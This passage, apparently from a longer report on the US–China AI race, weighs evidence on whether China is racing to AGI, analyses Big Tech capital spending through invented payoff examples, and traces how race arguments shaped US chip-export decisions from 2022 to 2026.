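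Grace thinks people exaggerate how much formal agreement a slowdown would need. Almost nobody eats sand, even though no treaty forbids it, because it is bad for the person who eats it. If governments came to see unaligned superintelligence in the same way, most would avoid building it even without inspectors. The comparison has limits, because governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Like the pause letter, Grace also lists technologies that countries have held back out of caution, but none of the civilian ones promised military dominance.

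Rivals who don't trust each other could use threats instead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that each country should be ready to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, with cyberattacks if possible and missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the idea seriously because it would remove much of the reward for racing. But it would probably only cause a delay, and if AI companies became too secure to hack, missiles would be the only option left. A government could then start a war by striking a data centre that it wrongly suspected of housing the decisive project.

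Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider that case unrealistic, because they think a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Advocates of racing usually claim that China will race whatever other countries do. Who is right depends on what China's government and companies are trying to build, so a model or payoff table is not enough to settle the question.

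## Whether China is racing to AGI

China's government has wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017, and the heads of several Chinese companies want to build AGI. But the strong version of the race claim is that the Chinese state is trying to reach AGI first because it expects a lasting advantage over the United States. Public evidence for this is thin, although the government makes most of its decisions in private.

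### Competition and a race for lasting dominance

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguishes ordinary competition over an important technology from a race for lasting dominance, in which the leader's advantage at some point becomes permanent. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues quote the paper at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

He thinks such a turning point is plausible. But he objects that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and he does not see China trying to win this one. He says the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West and does not reflect how people in China talk about AI. The actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

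Ó hÉigeartaigh also points out that a government can take many of the same actions whether it is racing to AGI or treating AI as a "normal" strategic technology. In the second case it still has reasons to subsidise chips, train engineers and worry about falling behind, so such policies can't show whether China is racing to AGI. Stronger evidence of a race would be AGI as a stated national goal, computing power concentrated on a single effort, and unusual secrecy.

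### What Chinese officials have planned

The most detailed official statement is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI+, in which the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for how widely people and companies should use AI. Smart devices and AI agents should reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered an "intelligent economy". Most of the text lists uses for AI in science, industry, shopping, daily life, government and international cooperation, including crop breeding, elder care and carbon markets.

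Transformer points out that AI+ does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which changed economies gradually as people found uses for them. A government that thinks of AI this way has much to gain from adopting it early and widely, but little reason to expect that the first country to cross a threshold will dominate the rest.

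The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, mentions general AI. According to the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the mention is half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages, under which officials are to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

Readers disagree about how much the plan's mention of AGI means. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A commenter on the LessWrong post replies that the same Chinese term has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is a better translation. If so, the drafters may only have meant AI that is useful for many kinds of task. According to another comment, even half a sentence in a Five-Year Plan can matter,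 because the plan sets top-level priorities, which usually affect promotions.

Transformer considers the wording cautious and takes it as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any particular approach. That seems right, but a government can want general AI without having decided how to pursue it. The half-sentence is weak evidence of such interest, and it mentions no deadline or rival.

The rest of the plan fits the pattern of AI+. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing puts broad deployment first "rather than focusing exclusively on frontier innovation". The planners still want frontier research too.

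### Money and computing power

Chinese AI developers have much less money than American ones. Transformer reports that Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies aiming for AGI, has raised around $2 billion, including its stock market listing. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two countries, since Zhipu is a start-up and a large company such as Alibaba can pay for AI out of its other businesses. But American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are instead competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

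Low spending is better evidence of a country's means than of its goals. Chinese companies can't freely buy the best chips, so they would spend less on them even if their government were desperate to reach AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. With more of both, that bet might make sense.

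The lack of central control over computing power is better evidence that China is not racing. A government racing to AGI with too few chips would have a strong reason to move them from ordinary users to its best laboratory. Transformer finds no concerted effort to pool chips this way, and calls pooling a necessary condition for a serious state effort. "Necessary" is too strong, since a government could instead back one or two companies that already have large clusters. In AI+, the State Council also called for breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters and for better connections between the country's data centres. These would help ordinary users, but they would also make pooling easier later.

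Rendall and colleagues find no secrecy in Chinese AI research comparable to the controls that surrounded nuclear weapons research. China's cabinet has encouraged companies and universities to publish their models openly. That policy makes more sense for a country that is behind and wants foreigners to use its products than for one that expects a few months' lead to decide the future.

These accounts are not fully independent. Transformer's reporter has written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on both. But the text of AI+ itself supports their main claim about the emphasis on applications.

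### The evidence that China is racing

Several Chinese executives say plainly that they want AGI. Transformer names the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, and Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that AGI is now Alibaba's primary objective. Some prominent Chinese scientists disagree with Silicon Valley about how to build it. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that bigger language models will be enough and thinks AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. He is still proposing a way to reach AGI, so his doubts should not reassure anyone who fears that China will get there.

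These ambitions show that Chinese companies are racing to AGI. Beijing probably has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones, so a company's goal could quickly become a national one if officials came to believe in it.

Official language is also more competitive than the pages on elder care suggest. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told a study session that China must occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). In April 2025 he called on the country to "secure a competitive edge in AI", according to the state news agency's summary, cited in Wong's *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* (2025). Wong notes that Xi did not name the United States.

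In its Five-Year Plan, China pledges to use "extraordinary measures" to become a global leader in AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The plan's goals also include high-performance AI chips, the software to run them and new model architectures (AI News, 2026). The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan prioritises the armed forces' shift to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and autonomous systems.

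Public money backs these aims. AI+ includes more government funding and "patient" and "strategic" capital. Amadori and colleagues write that the government has announced a 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) investment in AI and robotics. Their source is an announcement by the state-owned Bank of China, so at least some of the money may be loans that companies have to repay. The sum also covers much more than frontier models.

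All this shows that China is competing seriously for technological and military strength, but Chinese officials who say that AGI will settle the contest are much harder to find. Späth (2026) makes the opposing case in *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs. He argues that most countries do not need frontier models, but that for the United States and China AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post", because the best models, the most computing power and the best people will largely determine which of them dominates. But his own findings weaken this argument, because he describes a "rubber-band" pattern in which open models catch up with the leaders within months. If that pattern continues, finishing first will bring only a short advantage, though Späth says it may not last.

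Whether China is racing also depends on what counts as winning. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that winning means the world "runs on the American technology stack" (quoted by Transformer). By that definition, China is plainly a competitor. The State Council wants "internationally influential" open-source projects and promises to help poorer countries build up their AI, so China is seeking many of the same customers. If the United States came second, American companies would lose sales and Washington would lose influence, but the country would not come under Chinese rule.

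### What public documents can't show

A secret programme would not appear in a published plan, just as public American government papers from 1943 did not mention the Manhattan Project. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes Beijing's internal debates as opaque, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and rule changes. This makes the evidence more circumstantial than it is for the United States. American intelligence agencies may know more than they publish.

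Treating the absence of evidence as a sign of concealment would be a mistake, though, as it was when Lanphier saw too few Soviet missile tests. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress in the past, and suggests that intelligence analysts follow the electricity use of data centres, chip smuggling and the work of leading researchers. A programme that needed hundreds of thousands of chips would leave such traces, but a change of mind among a few leaders would not, at least at first.

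### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Kiss cited similar estimates of three to six months in The Washington Times.

These figures don't measure the overall gap between the two countries. Epoch's compares models that anyone can download with models that companies keep to themselves. Many strong open models are Chinese, but American companies publish open models too, and a Chinese company can keep its best one private. The British figure compares only two Chinese models with the leaders, and only at breaking into computers. A model that is four months behind at that could be much further behind, or ahead, at something else.

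A gap in months also does not show which country could reach AGI first. Copying a leader's models, as Anthropic says three Chinese developers did, is a cheap way to stay four months behind, but it does not help a developer overtake the leader. The estimates leave out unreleased models and how many copies of a model each country could run at once.

The estimates also do not measure intent. The Lowy Institute describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" and expects them to follow closely if American laboratories reach superintelligence, much as other countries followed with the atomic bomb. If Chinese leaders expect the same, they have little reason to spend more to be first, unless they believe the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, which would make planning to follow reckless.

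### Whether American pressure has made China race harder

The order of events rules out the simplest version of the self-fulfilling prophecy.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | | A national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
| October 2018 | | Xi calls for the "high ground" in AI |
| October 2022 | Broad controls on advanced chips | |
| January 2025 | | DeepSeek releases R1 |
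| April 2025 | | Xi calls for self-reliance and a "competitive edge" |
| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan declares a race for global dominance | |
| August 2025 | | AI+ sets targets for adoption |
| March 2026 | | The Five-Year Plan mentions general AI |

China's ambition to lead in AI came five years before the chip controls, so the controls did not create it. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the plan is the first since the controls began, but that China's ambitions in high technology go back decades. The emphasis on domestic chips may be partly a response to the controls, but the dates alone cannot show how much of it would have existed without them.

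Companies' responses to the American export controls are easier to document. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American rules, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The controls made AI development in China costlier and less certain, and developers adjusted to the hardware they could get. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, argues that the controls "significantly slow[ed]" the growth of China's chipmaking, Fortune (2026) reports. His view is compatible with the worry that the controls provoke China, because pressure can make a government try harder and still leave it further behind.

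Beijing has also become more guarded. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the authorities told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or that Washington might detain them as bargaining chips. The warning is a documented reaction to hostility between the two countries and a small step towards the secrecy that Rendall and colleagues did not find, but it does not show that China has a programme to build AGI.

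The larger claims are still conjecture. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's response as a "snowball effect", but the published summary gives no evidence for this. Rendall and colleagues write more carefully that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. There is some evidence against the larger claims. A month after the Trump administration declared a race for global dominance in July, China's cabinet published a plan about AI adoption that did not mention AGI. This evidence is weak because officials had surely drafted most of the plan before the declaration. But the Five-Year Plan came eight months after the declaration, and its wording changed by only half a sentence. In September 2026, Beijing also agreed to a dialogue with Washington on AI.

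American actions have also given Chinese planners mixed signals. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. These decisions are hard to reconcile with a determined American race to AGI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that the two governments may not agree on what they are competing for. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed vastly about how destructive the weapons were. If officials in Beijing think of AI as something like electricity, they will probably see chip controls as an attempt to keep China poor, while officials in Washington may see a Chinese subsidy for data centres as a bid to rule the world if they think of AI as something like a nuclear weapon.

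## 2023 to 2026: the race argument in investment

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in 2026, mostly for data centres and chips. That is nearly three times what they spent in 2024, according to figures in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), an independent analyst's quarterly count. Executives have defended the spending by arguing that building too little is a worse mistake than building too much. This argument resembles the race framing, but it can also hold in an ordinary competitive market, so the spending alone doesn't show that anyone believes in a race to AGI.

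### Why executives would rather build too much

On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (July 2024), Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whether the big cloud companies were about to build more than their customers needed. Pichai replied, without mentioning China, AGI or a finish line, that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He said surplus data centres would last for years and Google could find other uses for them, whereas failing to be "at the front" would do much more damage.

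Alphabet's capex was $13 billion that quarter and $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Pichai's answer would have justified either figure, because he told investors which mistake was worse but not how much spending was enough.

Mark Zuckerberg applied the same argument to superintelligence in September 2025. He told the journalist Alex Heath that it would be very unfortunate if Meta ended up "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars", but that the risk of building too slowly was higher. He gave the example of a company that builds on the assumption that superintelligence is five years away, then finds that it is possible in three (Smith 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). That company would be "out of position" on what he expects to be the most important technology in history. In the same interview, he said it was "quite possible" that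 AI was a bubble (Molla, *Zuckerberg*).

A month later he gave investors a fuller version in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). Meta would be ready if superintelligence came early, and if it came late, would use the extra computing power for its existing business of selling advertising and recommending posts. In the worst case, Meta would "just slow building new infrastructure for some period" until it needed all the capacity it already had. Zuckerberg therefore thought that Meta could not safely slow its construction now but could do so later.

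### When the bet is worth making

The following invented example shows how much this argument depends on the size of the prize. A project loses 60 if it fails and gains 600 if it succeeds. With a chance of success *p*, it is worth funding if

*p* × 600 > (1 − *p*) × 60,

which means *p* > 60/660, or about 9.1%. A board can think the project will probably fail and still be right to approve it. In Zuckerberg's terms, a company could risk $200 billion on a 9.1% chance if success would bring it $2 trillion, which was roughly Meta's entire stock market value when he spoke.

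Belief in a race raises the estimated gain from success, which is 600 in this example. If success only meant a healthy new line of business, the gain might be 90, and the project would need a 40% chance of success to be approved. Someone who persuades the board that the winner takes the whole market can get the same project approved with less than a quarter of that chance.

But the calculation changes if several companies make the same bet. Suppose five companies each spend 60 and the technology, if it works, brings in 660 in total. Each company receives 132 if they share this equally, or 132 on average if one takes everything and all five are equally likely to win. Either way, the bet is worthwhile only if the technology has at least a 45.5% chance of working. With eleven companies, the bet would break even only if success were certain.

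Pichai's and Zuckerberg's fallbacks lower the threshold further. In the table, a failed data centre still has some use, and a company that stays out loses part of its existing business if the technology works.

| Assumptions | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| One company takes the whole prize | 9.1% |
| Five companies share it | 45.5% |
| Five share it, and a failed project is still worth 40 | 21.7% |
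| Five share it, and staying out costs 200 if the technology works | 18.1% |
| Five share it, with both the fallback and the cost of staying out | 6.8% |

The last threshold is lower than the first, even though no company wins the race. A large company with a profitable business to protect and other uses for its computers can therefore justify heavy spending without believing that the race has a finish line. Google fits this description well, since many investors fear that AI will take users away from its search engine.

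Economists call spending of this kind preemptive investment. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 why an established company may outbid a newcomer for a new technology. For example, an established company with a monopoly might earn 100, but only 35 if a newcomer entered and competition lowered prices. The newcomer would also earn 35. The established company would then pay up to 65 to keep the newcomer out, while the newcomer would pay at most 35 to get in.

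Preemption can also erase the gain from being first. In 1985 Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole described a contest in which two firms each want to adopt a technology just before the other. Because both fear being second, one may adopt so early that being first is no more profitable than being second. In the invented example, competition similarly uses up most of the expected profit. If the technology has a 50% chance of working, the expected prize is 330. A single company spending 60 would expect a profit of 270, but five companies spending 60 each would expect a combined profit of 30. A sixth would turn that into an expected loss.

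The 9.1% threshold also applies to each addition to a budget. A company that has spent 60 and wants to spend another 60 should ask whether the new money raises its chance of success by more than 9.1 percentage points. A second data centre will usually raise that chance by less than the first did. An executive who says underinvesting is the greater risk is answering the easier question of whether to invest at all.

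### From $250 billion to more than $700 billion

The totals below are for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Those for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 come from Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2026). The rest come from Fitzgerald, including the figures for 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, which are calculated from Fitzgerald's percentages.

| Period | Combined capex |
|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion |
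| 2025 | about $410 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | over $130 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about $172 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | over $210 billion |
| Whole of 2026, as the companies forecast in October | $720–740 billion |

Other counts differ slightly because each company defines capex its own way. Epoch AI used the companies' regulatory filings, added Oracle, and found that capex grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. The filings don't separate AI from other spending, but the companies attribute most of the growth to AI.

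The spending has now caught up with the cash the companies' businesses bring in. In the first nine months of 2026, the four generated $498 billion from their operations and spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish report on their accounts. A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta bought back none of their own shares in those nine months, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025.

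The companies have also signed contracts for years ahead. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year, plus $152 billion of leases that had not begun and other obligations. If Google decided that AI should develop more slowly, it would still have to pay for much of the equipment.

### January 2025: a cheap rival

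DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and the model seemed to have cost far less to develop than the American models it rivalled. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell by 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in American stock market history.

Investors apparently feared that if developers could build good models with fewer chips, they would buy fewer. Someone who thought of AI mainly as a race might have concluded instead that a close rival would make American companies buy more chips.

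The companies kept spending. Meta had announced a 2025 budget of $60 billion to $65 billion on 24 January, after R1's release but before the crash, and Zuckerberg stood by it the following week. Microsoft kept its plan to spend $80 billion in its financial year. On 4 February Alphabet announced about $75 billion for 2025, up from $52.5 billion in 2024, and two days later Amazon said it would spend around $100 billion. Alphabet went on to spend $91.4 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and by October Meta expected to spend $70 billion to $72 billion.

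This sequence fits the race argument and other explanations equally well. Companies order chips and plan data centres many months ahead, so most of these budgets must have been nearly final before anyone at the companies had used R1. Executives could also argue that cheaper AI would attract more users and so require more computing power in total.

The belief that the winner takes everything explains the companies' reaction less well. If a small Chinese company could nearly match OpenAI's best released model within months, a lead in AI was probably worth less than people had thought. In the invented example, the 600 should have shrunk, and some projects worth funding in December should have failed the test in February. The companies raised their budgets instead. Either they had never expected a lasting lead, or they still expected one after R1, or they had other reasons to build.

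### What shareholders made of the argument

Shareholders have often reacted badly to news of higher AI spending. In October 2025 Zuckerberg told analysts that "we want to make sure we're not underinvesting", as Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) reports. Meta's shares fell 8% in after-hours trading, according to The Star's *Meta forecasts bigger capital costs next year* (2025). Meta also reported a one-off, non-cash tax charge of nearly $16 billion that day, but both reports link the fall to the spending plans.

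The reaction in October 2026 was much larger. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of combined market value after publishing their results, according to a Financial Times count in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, describes a mixed week:

- Alphabet fell almost 13%, the worst trading day in its history, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Its profit and revenue were below forecasts, and growth in search had slowed to 12%.
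- Amazon fell about 7% after missing forecasts and reporting a second consecutive quarter of negative free cash flow, the cash left after capex.
- Microsoft rose about 4% after beating forecasts, with 48% growth in its cloud business.

These investors seem to have judged the companies on profits and cash, as they would in any other industry. If most of them believed that the company with the most computing power would soon dominate the world economy, they should have welcomed Amazon's record spending. But they may expect some company to win that way and doubt that it will be Amazon.

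Shareholders have only limited power to act on such doubts. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders control a majority at Alphabet. Zuckerberg already makes the race argument, and his support alone is enough for it to affect Meta's budget of more than $135 billion. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder, so their executives have more reason to worry about a falling share price.

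### The pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training work after a series of security incidents. If slowing down means losing the race, investors should have moved money from both companies to their rivals.

This is hard to check because OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held when they paused. A private company gets a new valuation only when it raises money or its shareholders sell shares, and negotiating those deals can take months. Any change in valuation between two funding rounds would also reflect months of revenue growth, which was very fast at both companies. A higher valuation afterwards would therefore not show that investors approved of the pauses, or even ignored them.

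The big companies' spending plans allow a rougher comparison, because their forecasts came just before and just after the pauses.

| Capex forecast for 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $175 billion | $170 billion |

Microsoft blamed its small cut on late deliveries by suppliers. The companies also expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market". So the pauses did not visibly change the companies' plans. This is some evidence that a short halt does not deter investment in AI, but it is little evidence about a long one. A data centre takes years to build and mostly serves existing customers, who kept using AI when OpenAI and Anthropic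 stopped training new models for a few weeks.

The October share prices are not conclusive either. Alphabet competes with both companies and might have gained from their pauses, but it also owns part of Anthropic. Only Microsoft's shares rose, and it owns a large stake in OpenAI. Investors had by then known about the pauses for weeks, and Chittum attributes the price moves to the companies' results.

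### Other reasons to build

Revenue is the simplest alternative explanation for the spending, since a company with customers waiting has a good reason to build whether or not it is in a race. When Pichai answered Sandler in 2024, Google was building ahead of customer demand. Two years later, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said her company "still [had] demand that exceeds supply". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% a year in both 2027 and 2028 and might have a trillion dollars in revenue within five to ten years.

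Revenue doesn't fully explain the spending. Epoch AI found that the five largest companies' capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by about 23%, so they were still betting on future customers. The race also creates some of the demand, since OpenAI and Anthropic are among the biggest buyers of cloud computing, partly to keep up with each other. Microsoft and Amazon record these purchases as ordinary sales, even if rivalry motivated them.

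Until recently, the big companies could pay for nearly all of their AI buildout from their own profits, which made it easier to expand because they did not have to persuade a bank or a new investor. By the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had negative free cash flow. Alphabet had raised $85 billion by selling new shares, and Amazon had issued bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. The companies kept expanding after their own cash no longer covered the cost, so a surplus of cash can't be the main reason for the latest spending.

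The race framing may lower AI companies' borrowing costs. The AI Now Institute argues that it makes American AI companies seem "too strategically important" for the government to let them fail. Lenders who expect a rescue will accept lower interest. In the invented example, a government that covered half of a failed project's loss would cut the threshold from 9.1% to 4.8%. The argument is plausible, but the institute does not measure whether lenders expect a rescue.

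Changes to American tax law came too late and were too small to explain growth in investment of about 70% a year that began in 2023. Since July 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profit in the year they buy it, and Meta expects "significant cash tax savings" as a result. But companies could already deduct the cost over several years. At a tax rate of 21%, deducting the cost of a $100 server saves $21 either way. Getting the whole saving at once, instead of over six years, is worth about $3.50 at a discount rate of 8% a year. A saving of that size can bring some purchases forward.

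Fear of missing out is the hardest explanation for the investment to separate from the race argument. An executive whose company misses AI while everyone else invests will take the blame alone, but if all the companies overbuild, none will be singled out. Executives with this motive want to be among the leaders and don't care much whether anyone wins. Learning that leads are short should not discourage them, though it should somewhat discourage anyone who believes in a race for a lasting lead, so the companies' reaction to R1 fits fear of missing out better.

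Politics can also affect the figures that companies announce. At a White House dinner in September 2025, Zuckerberg told President Trump that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. A live microphone later recorded him telling Trump, "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." Meta's finance chief later said the figure covered all of its planned American investment, including business operations. Race talk in Washington may influence such pledges more than it influences what companies build.

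### Separating the words from the money

Meta talks much more openly about superintelligence than Amazon and Google do. Fitzgerald counted how often executives used the word on their calls with investors in October 2026, and found that Amazon's and Google's never did. Yet in the third quarter Amazon's capex was 118% higher than a year earlier and Google's was 114% higher, while Meta's rose by 80%. If talk of superintelligence drove spending, Meta's should probably have grown fastest. Three companies are far too few for a firm conclusion, and executives can think about a race without mentioning superintelligence. Fortune reports that Google's Pichai has described the brutal pace needed to compete in AI.

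Meta's budget is still the most likely to depend on the race argument. *Over $700 Billion for 2026*, a trade guide to the companies' plans, notes that Meta does not sell cloud capacity, so it can't justify its spending by citing waiting cloud customers, as Microsoft can. Zuckerberg also told investors that Meta was building early because superintelligence might arrive soon. Since investors could sue him for misleading them, this is better evidence of his reasons than a slogan in a speech. However, Meta's advertising business could also use more computing power, and he may have chosen the grander reason because it sounded better.

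Economists could test the race argument's effect on investors with an event study, which compares a share price's movement after an announcement with the movement expected from the rest of the market. But executives usually talk about the race on the same call in which they report profits and announce budgets. The price responds to all of it within minutes, so an event study of an ordinary results day can't isolate the effect of the race argument. A cleaner test would be to give fund managers the same spending plan with a randomly assigned explanation, either about customers or about beating rivals to superintelligence, and ask how much they would invest.

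Without such results, the case that race language moves investment depends on executives' statements and the order of events. Under the grades set out earlier, these are evidence of use and sequence, respectively. The comparison between Meta, Amazon and Google includes too few companies to count as evidence of association, and so far it points slightly against the claim.

### A thesis that was also a product

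Leopold Aschenbrenner used the race argument to raise money from investors. His hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, has the same name as his 2024 essay. Transformer reports that the fund is said to manage more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Acting on the essay's call for more computing and energy would probably raise the value of the fund's holdings.

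Someone who expects AGI soon and thinks the world has underestimated it would naturally invest on that belief. Aschenbrenner also took a risk, because a manager whose predictions fail will lose clients.

But the fund's returns can't show whether he is right about China. The fund makes money if companies keep buying chips and electricity, whether they are racing China, competing with one another or serving customers. It could do very well even if nobody wins the race, and a long pause in AI development would probably hurt it even if the pause prevented a disaster.

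His clients put money into a fund named after an essay about a race, which suggests that the framing can attract investment. But some may simply have wanted to own chip and energy companies and thought a former OpenAI researcher would choose them well. Separating the two motives would require knowing how much a fund with the same manager and holdings would have raised without the essay.

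## 2023 to 2026: the race argument in lawmaking

The reasons behind laws are better documented than the reasons behind investments, because legislators vote in public and governors explain their vetoes in writing. Between 2022 and 2026, politicians and companies cited the race with China in most major American decisions about AI. They usually got the outcome they wanted when a president could decide alone, but lost several times when the matter went to a vote.

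### Chip exports: one argument for two policies

The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Transformer, citing Wired, traces the key work on the restrictions to a few people who had overlapped at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford and worked at Eric Schmidt's AI commission. After ChatGPT came out, three ideas spread among American officials: AGI would arrive soon, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. If all three are true, a government has good reason to keep chips from its rival.

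President Trump's officials kept the talk of a race but changed the policy more than once.

| Date | Decision | Effect on exports |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden's officials restrict advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Trump's officials require licences for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China | Tighter |
| July 2025 | They let H20 sales resume | Looser |
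| December 2025 | They agree to sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers | Looser |
| November 2026 | They act against Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres | Tighter |

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia said in the autumn that it had halted H200 shipments to China. In November, House leaders of both parties backed new chip restrictions in the annual defence bill, amid allegations that a Singapore company had helped supply China with restricted chips.

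Supporters defended both policies in terms of the race. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* quotes John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, as calling it essential to keep "a decisive lead in the AI race". David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei would make only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He calls computing power China's main "chokepoint", but thinks the American advantage will last only if US policy protects it.

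On the other side, Nvidia argued that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips because he thought a ban would push China to build its own chips. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* blames poorly communicated export controls for encouraging other countries to replace American suppliers with local ones. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that Biden's controls may well have pushed Chinese companies to innovate more instead of holding them back.

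Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that the United States must stay ahead of China, but they disagree about the effect of letting chips reach China. Feith expects the chips to help a rival build better models, while Sacks expects them to keep the buyer dependent on American technology. The shared premise cannot explain why Washington tightened the controls in 2022 and loosened them in 2025. If officials would have cited the race to justify either decision, their citing it is almost no evidence of their reasons.

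Which version of the race an official believes in may matter more. Biden's advisers who expected AGI soon wanted to hold chips back from China. Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, called imminent AGI "a distraction", and the Trump administration approved sales. Someone who expects AGI soon wants to weaken the rival before it gets there, while someone who sees a contest for market share wants customers. But commercial interest fits the pattern just as well. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips, wanted tight controls, while Nvidia, which sells chips, wanted loose ones.

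In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes Washington's strategy as "maximum acceleration, paired with maximum denial" of chips and technology to Beijing. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration consistently did both. Biden's officials withheld chips but also asked American developers for their safety test results, while Trump's officials removed rules at home and approved chip sales abroad.

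Much of this history comes from *When the chips are down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors Liu, Snell and Hashim, on which Transformer based its article. They trace how technology companies used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. For example, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

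Cases like this are evidence that people used the race argument before a decision was made, but not that it caused the decision. The Pentagon might have bought Scale's services anyway. The paper does not claim that everyone who tells the story is insincere. Transformer discloses that its main funder financed CSET and the RAND Corporation, two of the organisations it credits with shaping Biden's policy.

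### Antitrust, privacy and six Senate hearings

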